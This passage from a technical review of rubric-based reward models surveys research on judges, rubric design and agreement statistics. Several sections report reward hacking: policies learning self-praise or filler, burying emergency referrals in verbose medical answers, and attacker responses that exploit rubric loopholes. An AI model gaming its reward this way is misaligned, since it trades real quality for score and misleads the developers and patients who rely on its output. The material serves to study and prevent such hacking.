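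Together, the two models averaged 70.1% on ten sets of response pairs, compared with 57.7% when the original Qwen3-8B did both jobs and 61.7% for the best 7-billion-parameter judge. Their lead over that judge reached 20 points on tests of explicit instructions but was small on the human preferences in HelpSteer3 (67.0% against 65.2%). The pattern was similar for policies trained with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 79.5 on an instruction-following benchmark when the rubric judge chose the training pairs, compared with 76.0 when a Skywork classifier chose them. Across two general chatbot benchmarks, the policy averaged 48.6 with the rubric judge and 47.9 with the classifier.

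Many of the criteria were redundant. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, randomly deleted one to three criteria from rubrics of this kind, most of which had at least seven, and retrained a judge on the rest. The judge's accuracy changed by no more than 0.42 points.

Their own method compares the responses in detail before writing criteria. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model assesses each response on the aspects relevant to the prompt and must quote the passages that support each remark. It then turns the differences into a short rubric. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter generator on 3,000 examples and gave its rubrics to a Qwen3-8B judge with no training of its own. RMB in the table is another benchmark of response pairs.

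| Rubric given to the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Written in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Written after a detailed comparison | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Training the generator on 12,000 examples instead of 1,000 raised the average only from 85.6% to 86.0%.

The generator in *CDRRM* receives both responses before it writes the rubric, so it can turn a fault in one of them into a criterion. For one executive summary request, it wrote that the answer must not break off mid-sentence, which is what the rejected response did. Some of the gain may therefore come from the generator finding faults that the judge would otherwise have to find. Such a rubric also applies only to that pair, whereas one written from the prompt alone can score every response in a GRPO group.

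### When a rubric misleads the judge

A bad rubric can be worse than no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to judge response pairs, then had the original versions of those models write rubrics for them. GPT-5 rated each rubric from 1 to 5 on how well it captured the prompt's intent and separated the chosen response from the rejected one. The researchers picked 300 difficult pairs from *RM-Bench* that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one poor one (1 or 2).

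| Rubric | Tülu 3 8B judge | Qwen3-8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Poor rubrics lowered each judge's accuracy by more than 10 points, and a typical rubric barely helped. GPT-5 considered the correct preference when rating the rubrics, so a rubric was rated "good" partly because it favored the right response. The drop in accuracy still shows that these judges follow bad criteria on pairs they could have judged correctly without a rubric.

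The remedy is to train the generator to write better rubrics and the judge to reject bad ones. For each pair in a preference dataset, the original model writes 16 rubrics. The researchers then measure how strongly a judge favours the correct verdict with each rubric *ρ*:

$$m(\rho) = \log p(\text{correct} \mid \rho) - \log p(\text{wrong} \mid \rho)$$

A rubric is helpful if this margin is above both zero and the margin without a rubric, and misleading if it is below both. Suppose a judge gives response A only a 40% chance of being better, a margin of −0.41. A helpful rubric might make the judge check the division, raising the chance to 80% and the margin to 1.39. A misleading rubric about warmth might lower the chance to 20% and the margin to −1.39. A rubric that raised the chance to 45% would be neither, because the verdict would still be wrong.

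DPO trains the generator on the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. GRPO trains the judge to label the rubric as helpful or misleading before giving a verdict, with one reward for a correct label and another for a correct verdict. At inference, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, up from 74.7% for a judge trained without rubrics. That matched the 78.4% such a judge reached with rubrics from a model four times larger. Tülu 3 rose from 55.0% to 58.3%, well below the 70.4% it reached with the larger model's rubrics. Poor rubrics lowered the new Qwen judge's score less than the ordinary one's. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the new judge fell from 76% to 70%, while the ordinary judge fell from 73% to 52%. The new judge used about 2.5 times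 as many tokens, but it still beat an ordinary judge that used the same number on repeated votes.

Choosing criteria by their effect on verdicts can favor ones that separate responses well but have little to do with the task. When Qian and colleagues selected criteria only by how clearly and consistently the criteria separated sample responses, 17.84% of those selected were invalid for the task. Checking validity first removed these and raised average pairwise accuracy from 49.0% to 49.9%.

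### What a rubric score measures

A rubric reward measures how well a response meets written criteria, as one judge interprets them, and those criteria may omit important requirements. In Qian and colleagues' tests, rubrics that a language model wrote from the prompt covered only about 40% to 60% of the experts' criteria, depending on the method and on which model did the matching.

The judge adds further error when it checks responses against the rubric. The same researchers edited correct responses so that each broke exactly one expert criterion, then asked two judges to check each response against the whole list. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got every verdict right for 27% of the responses, and Llama 3.1 405B did so for 34%. A response counted as a failure if even one verdict was wrong, so accuracy on individual criteria was higher.

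Judges also err in different directions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had eight judges check 624 citations for whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The judges' F1 scores for support were statistically indistinguishable. But even judges with similar F1 scores differed substantially in how many citations they passed, and in whether they tended to accept bad ones or reject good ones. Price was a poor guide to quality, since GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 on relevance (0.91) and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 14 times as much per decision, had the lowest (0.70).

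A classifier's preference score combines everything that influenced the labellers and has no fixed zero, while a rubric score of 0.54 means that the response earned 54% of the available points. Rubric scores still aren't fully comparable across prompts, because one rubric may be harder to satisfy than another. With yes-or-no verdicts, the dose rubric allows only 14 different scores, so ties are more common than with a classifier. Anything missing from the rubric has no effect on the weighted sum. If response A added that doubling the dose is fine when a fever persists, it would still score 0.46, because no criterion in the table forbids such advice.

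When rubric criteria are derived from preference pairs, the rubric score partly measures the labeller's preferences, as a classifier's score does. If a labeller chose response B, a model asked to explain the choice will probably list B's friendly tone and its advice on spacing. A rubric that put the correct dose first would score A higher, contradict the label and fail the consistency check. Only rubrics that reproduce the labeller's choice pass, even when that choice is a mistake. The helpful rubrics in *C2* depend on preference labels in the same way.

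In *OpenRubrics*, the rubrics for science and medical prompts depend directly on classifier reward models, because two of these models ranked the responses that formed the pairs. *OpenRubrics* acknowledges that the rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and data. Still, this is only partly a return to classifier scoring, since the hard rules come from the prompt itself and the criteria are readable. A developer who sees that a rubric lists a friendly tone but not the dose can correct it before using it, which is impossible with a classifier's weights.

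## What happens when a policy is trained on a rubric

A policy trained on a rubric can score higher without writing better responses because of problems with the judge, the criteria or the weighted sum. The judge may misread a criterion and give response B credit for a daily maximum it never states. The rubric may omit something important, as the dose rubric does by having no criterion against advice to double the dose. The weighted sum may also let easy points offset a serious error, which is how B outscored A despite the wrong dose.

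### Credit that stronger judges reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* kept the responses and rubrics fixed and compared judges to isolate misreading. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses but took no part in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each domain.

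Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits a response for including a daily maximum (2 points) and for a friendly tone (1 point), and the panel unanimously rejects only the daily maximum, the share is 2/3.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
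|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Medical policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in rejected credits. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern to the panel's scores. With the weak judge, they rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. They reached 31.6% with the strong judge.

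The initial 39% includes the weak judge's ordinary errors, so the rise is better evidence of hacking than the level is. In the strong-judge runs, some of the rejected credits may be disagreements between equally good judges. On a separate set of responses marked by human experts, gpt-oss-120b and the panel members matched the experts about equally well, with F1 scores of around 80, compared with around 75 for GPT-4o-mini.

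GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 rejected credits, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here apply these types to response B.

| Misreading | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for spacing and a daily maximum, and B gives only the spacing |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The judge infers a daily maximum from B's advice on spacing |
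| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for signs of overdose, and B says only when to seek help |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. A stronger judge therefore makes fewer errors but still makes every type. Splitting compound criteria into single claims might prevent many errors of the first type, though the study did not test this.

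### Signs that hacking has begun

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training. The same study proposes a cheaper measure, the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. The researchers put the rubric *C* in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses to each of 300 questions, and compute

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\,\big]$$

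where *ℓ* is the average log probability per token. Suppose a response averages −0.6 per token when the policy sees the rubric and −0.9 when it does not. The gap is −0.3. As training teaches the policy to write without the rubric what it would have written with it, the gap moves towards zero.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score rose until the end of training or close to it, so it gave no sign that training should stop. With the weak judge, the gap peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or reversed.

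The gap works because a policy that sees the rubric follows it well from the start. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded 0.38 without it. But the gap shows only whether the policy is getting closer to rubric-guided writing, so if the rubric omits something important, the gap can keep improving while the responses get worse.

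Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the start of reward hacking by planting a known weakness in the judge. They added 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever a response had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. They also recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when it diverged from the score with the bonus. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses passed set thresholds.

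A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy hacked the judge in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On an instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting particular words at step 116 and self-praise at step 478. In the first 60 steps, responses containing those words had been slightly better, while responses containing self-praise had been worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy finds a shortcut sooner when it accompanies good work, because ordinary learning reinforces it. Most shortcuts spread quickly once the policy found them. One shortcut, a set format, spread more slowly, probably because the policy could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

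General benchmarks could miss the damage. Self-praise lowered the instruction-following score from 33.3 to 23.7 but did not lower the score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. On medical questions, the policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, against 47.4 for one trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking began, using only the inputs, outputs and scores. That point may be harder to find with a real judge, whose overlapping biases are more complex than the planted bonuses.

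### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that reads every criterion correctly can still reward a worse response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this by comparing the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Their average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, show where they found the trained policy worse.

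| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers trace this to how the rubrics assign weight. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% depended on the absence of errors or other faults. After training, responses met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the absence criteria, down from 51.6%. Responses also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

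As the policy met more presence criteria, its responses contained more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims was not associated with how many of those criteria it met. This suggests the policy made more errors because it wrote more, without becoming less accurate per claim. These are correlations, and the researchers did not train a policy on a rubric with a different balance of criteria.

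On HealthBench prompts, the same policy lost only 0.24 points of overall quality. The paper links the smaller loss to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on absence. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who rated quality did not see them, so the difference more likely comes from the prompts.

The judges without a rubric were not neutral either. Their instructions told them to score a long response with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which is reasonable for medical advice but favours the original model's style. Each training setting also had only one run.

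### Easy points that offset a serious miss

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation: the weighted sum lets a policy skip the decision that matters and make up the points on other criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies on medical rubrics and measured their coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own detailed criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

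The 4-billion-parameter policy's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which is not to bury the emergency referral in verbose text.

Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points by which paraphrasing changed it. A policy could therefore omit the most important advice, mention one more medical term and still gain reward.

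They then changed one part of the training at a time, with three runs for each setting.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty (*β* = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 |
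| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Length alone does not explain the loss of appropriateness, since responses 42% shorter were barely more appropriate. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help either, although it would put A ahead in the dose example. The strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but largely by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

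A different evaluation judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order. The size of the drop is less certain, since it was 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. In one run, the share of physician criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 27.5% before training to 46% after. The study did not change the training judge, so misreading by that judge may account for part of the loss.

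### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed repair, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only when the response meets everything in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

*I<sub>k</sub>* is a group of criteria and *W<sub>k</sub>* is their total weight, ignoring signs. *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the response does what it should or, when the criterion describes a fault, if that fault is absent.

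Suppose the dose rubric has one group worth 6 points, for the correct dose and the working, and another worth 7, for the other four criteria. Response A meets both criteria in the first group and keeps its score of 6/13, or 0.46. Response B fails the first group because its dose is wrong and the second because it never states the daily maximum, so its score falls from 0.54 to 0.

Grouping also changes how much reward a policy gains from each improvement. Under the weighted sum, showing the working always adds 2/13, or 0.15. With grouping, it adds 6/13 when the dose is right and nothing when the dose is wrong, so a policy that gets the dose right 10% of the time would gain only about 0.05 on average from showing it.

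Grouping only partly fixes the problem because the group scores are still added together. If B stated the daily maximum, it would complete the second group, score 7/13 and beat A again, even though its dose would still be wrong. Putting all six criteria in one group would prevent this, but A and B would then both score 0. When the researchers tried a single group, about two thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compared had identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. Appropriateness was 36.9, and coverage was 33.5, lower than with several groups.

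ProRubric rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, such as "fails if it delays urgent care". The judge reads the description and gives one verdict for the whole group. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5.

Even with these changes, the trained policy recovered less than two fifths of the lost appropriateness and stayed well below the untrained model's score of 54.1. Its responses averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose the new policy's responses over the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's. Adding a mild KL penalty (*β* = 0.01) to the grouped reward raised appropriateness to 48.0 and kept almost half of the coverage gain. With the weighted sum, the same penalty left appropriateness at 27.9.

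Imitation did better on this test. The developers of the medical rubrics also published example responses, each the best of six by rubric score. Fine-tuning the same model on those examples raised appropriateness to 66.3, with HealthBench coverage about equal to ProRubric's, but accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points. Because the examples did not come from the policy itself, this result does not cleanly separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning. It does show that rubric data can be useful without being used as a reward.

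The loss also depended on the subject. For a wider comparison, the researchers asked four general questions about each response, including whether it addressed the main request first and avoided unnecessary material. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
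| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under both rewards. Under the weighted sum, dialogue responses became somewhat less appropriate, mostly because they included needless material, but judges without a rubric still preferred the trained policy. In science, those judges disagreed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always choosing the trained policy and GPT-5.6-luna almost always choosing the original. Whether extra material counts as a loss depends on how much the judge values completeness.

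### Omission or aggregation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents aggregation as an alternative to the omission account. The strongest support for aggregation is that appropriateness rose by 8.9 points in the run that grouped the medical criteria without changing their wording. Omission could not explain this difference, because both rewards used the same list of criteria.

Another of its experiments supports the omission account almost as well. The researchers kept the weighted sum and added one criterion requiring a direct answer that stays in scope and suits the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The new criterion closely resembles the physician criteria used for testing, so some of the gain comes from training the policy on nearly what the test measures. Still, the two repairs together did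 better than either alone, which suggests that they address partly separate faults.

Giving one rating for the whole list may make up for missing criteria as well as fix the aggregation, because the judge can mark a response down for burying its advice even if no criterion mentions this. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3 against 36.8), so it is not essential to require that a response meet every criterion in a group. In science, changing the aggregation without merging and rewriting the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

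The earlier study used a weighted sum throughout, so its results could not show whether its judges disagreed because criteria were missing or because good coverage had offset serious faults. For medicine, the evidence best supports the view that aggregation and omission each account for a sizeable part of the loss. Neither repair returned the policy to its starting level, even when the two were combined.

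### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves out a random share of the criteria each time. The judge scores all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them, and the method needs no extra judge calls.

If dropout removes three of the six criteria in the dose example, there are 20 possible reduced rubrics. B beats A on ten of them, A beats B on nine, and they tie on one. B always wins on the full rubric, so dropout removes most of the steady pressure towards B. It does not create pressure towards A, because half of the reduced rubrics omit the criterion for the correct dose.

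Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored them on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter policy's peak reference scores and their averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
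| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have scored higher than continuing with dropout, especially in science, but a developer needs a trustworthy second measurement to find the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria did worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. Giving more weight to criteria on which the responses differed also did worse.

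Random dropout works poorly when several criteria repeat one requirement. If two criteria both require the correct dose, dropping each with 50% probability removes the requirement only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%. That change raised the reference score late in training by 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three policy sizes. Nearly every setting had only one run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

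### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before a policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the defective response now scores lower and a reviewer approves the changes. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

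In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the response gets full marks until the repair adds a location check.

The repaired rubrics picked the better response in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria.

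Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that controlled for length or style. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because GPT-4.1 judged the finished policies and the results don't show whether a reference score declined during training. The method also searches only for bad responses that earn full marks. Response B meets four of the six criteria, so it would not count as a successful attack even though it outscores A. Adversarial repair therefore finds omissions and vague wording but does not directly test whether easy points can offset a serious miss.

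*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a rubric scores an honest response above one written to exploit it. The benchmark has 169 tasks whose supplied evidence cannot support the requested answer, plus 48 answerable tasks to detect rubrics that reward refusal too readily. A language model writes a rubric from the question and evidence. An attacker then writes a response to that rubric, and a judge scores it against an honest response that explains why the evidence cannot support the requested answer. The rubric fails if the attack scores at least as high as the honest response and makes a claim that the evidence does not support.

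One task requires an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence includes no such probability and no trials of preventing infection. One criterion in a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit for answering 0.0%, which treats missing evidence as evidence of no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while the honest response scored 36.

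Across 150 tasks, the attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics from each of eleven models. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the success rate ranged from 36% to 98%. The attacks never succeeded there against rubrics written from a verified list of permitted and forbidden claims, so the weakness is in the generated criteria, and good rubrics for these tasks are possible.

The exact rates depend heavily on the model that checks for forbidden claims. Three versions of that check, applied to the same 45 rubrics, responses and scores, gave success rates of 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6%. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy. Their attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training usually learns about it only through the reward, so the benchmark can show that a loophole exists but not how soon a policy would find it.

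## Measuring how far the signals agree

Researchers can compare a reward signal with labels to measure how often it is right, or with another signal to see whether the two would reward the same responses. Most published figures compare signals with labels, but two signals with equal accuracy may still disagree on most pairs.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose two signals each rank 70 of 100 pairs correctly, with no ties. How often they agree depends on where their errors fall.

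| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same pairs | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| Independent | 49 | 42 | 9 | 58% |
| On different pairs | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |

If two signals have accuracies *a* and *b* that add up to at least 1, their agreement can lie anywhere between *a* + *b* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. A 70-billion-parameter classifier, INF-ORM, and a generative judge, Claude Opus 4, both had an average score of 76.5%. But the judge did better on factual accuracy (82.7% against 74.1%) and the classifier did better on safety (96.4% against 89.5%). They must therefore have erred on different prompts at least some of the time, though how often can't be determined from the averages.

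Errors usually overlap more than chance would predict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation *φ* between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

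$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This happened more often between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. The measure needs questions with several wrong answers, because two signals that both rank a pair of responses wrongly necessarily agree.

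Classifiers can also resemble each other more than they resemble people. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had several classifiers rank possible answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and compared their rankings with votes from a ranking website. It measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.55 between two classifiers and 0.29 between a classifier and the voters. If there were no ties, two classifiers put about 78% of pairs in the same order, and a classifier and the voters about 65%. The website's voters may differ from the annotators whose choices trained the classifiers, so the gap may not all be error.

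### Best-of-N accuracy and ties

Pairwise accuracy treats each pair separately. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which a signal gives the best of N responses the highest score, so the signal fails a prompt if even one other response scores higher. RewardBench 2 uses one correct response and three incorrect ones in most areas, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%, from 50% with pairs.

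A signal's pairwise accuracy does not determine its best-of-N accuracy. If a signal had a 70% chance of ranking the correct response higher in each of three independent comparisons, it would get all three right 34% of the time. Real signals usually do better because the three comparisons share the same correct response, and if that response scores high, it tends to outscore all the others.

Both measures also ignore preferences between equally good answers. One part of RewardBench 2 therefore uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. A strong preference for "red" over "green" would lower the model's score on this part but would not affect its accuracy.

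Across 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with results on seven other tests in which the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. The score predicted the results of PPO training less well. In a comparison of 17 classifiers, policies trained with low-scoring classifiers were worse, but policies trained with classifiers scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 were similar in quality. Classifiers built from a different line of models than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark.

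Ties complicate all of these comparisons. Suppose a judge scores 100 pairs and gets 40 right, 20 wrong and 40 tied. Its accuracy depends on how the researchers count the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count as errors | 40% |
| Count as half right | 60% |
| Leave out | 67% |

Wang, Zhang and Choi gave ties half credit, the expected result of breaking them by coin toss. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* extends this rule to larger groups. If several responses share the highest score, the signal's credit is the fraction of them that are truly best.

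Agreement calculated without ties shows how good a signal's preferences are, but not how often it has one. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compared two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.8, which used the same rubric to score four attempts at each of 200 writing tasks. They agreed on which attempt was better in 77.9% of the pairs that neither judge scored as a tie. On 89.5% of the tasks, both judges gave at least one of the same attempts their highest score, but ties can raise this figure, because a judge that gave all four attempts the same score would always share a top attempt with the other.

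### Correlation within and across prompts

Rank correlation measures how similarly two signals order a whole set of responses. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If the set covers many prompts, the correlation can be high because both signals give low scores to responses to hard prompts, even if neither separates better from worse responses to the same prompt.

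In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores supplied with the dataset. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The overall correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.

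Best-of-N depends only on differences within a prompt. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Landesberg also calculated recovery, the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

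Recovery was 21.0%. Unlike best-of-N accuracy, recovery gives partial credit for choosing a close second and penalises a very bad choice more than a slightly bad one.

The judge used only about 20 different scores, so it tied on two thirds of the pairs. It could still tell many of the tied responses apart when Landesberg asked it to compare them directly. On 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference had a preference, the judge nearly always chose a winner, with 78.5% accuracy. Over 7,000 matched pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with direct comparison. The 500 easy pairs in this set inflate both figures, and direct comparison did not always help in the stricter best-of-four tests.

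### Correcting for chance

Two judges that both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each judge kept its own mix of answers but gave them at random. With two equally common answers, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40.

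Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the labels on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, but its kappa was 0.51. Across 21 judges, the average gap between raw agreement and kappa was 38.6 points on MT-Bench and 10.2 on *RewardBench*. An uneven mix of labels is a better explanation for large gaps than balanced labels, which the paper suggests as the cause. Gemini's figures imply a chance agreement of 69%, and balanced labels would give 50% or less.

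Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. Suppose two judges check 100 responses for dangerous advice and each flags five, with no response flagged by both. They agree on 90 responses, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement as well for this reason. In the example, kappa is low because the judges never flag the same response, and reporting raw agreement makes it clear that they still seldom conflict.

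### Three families on one benchmark

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) compares classifiers, implicit rewards and generative judges on the same responses. The benchmark has 1,097 instances in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each contains four responses to one request in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and casual. Language models then wrote a prompt to suit each response, plus two paraphrases of that prompt. For the dose question, one prompt might come from a parent who wants only the number and another from one who wants the calculation explained. A good signal should change its ranking of the responses when the prompt calls for a different style, but not when the prompt is only paraphrased.

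The table shows eight of the 24 model configurations that Zhou and Li tested. Guessing would score 50% on pairs and 25% on best of four.

| Model | Scoring method | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Judge ranks all four | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Classifier | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Implicit reward from DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
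| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of "yes" | 66.8% | 43.8% |
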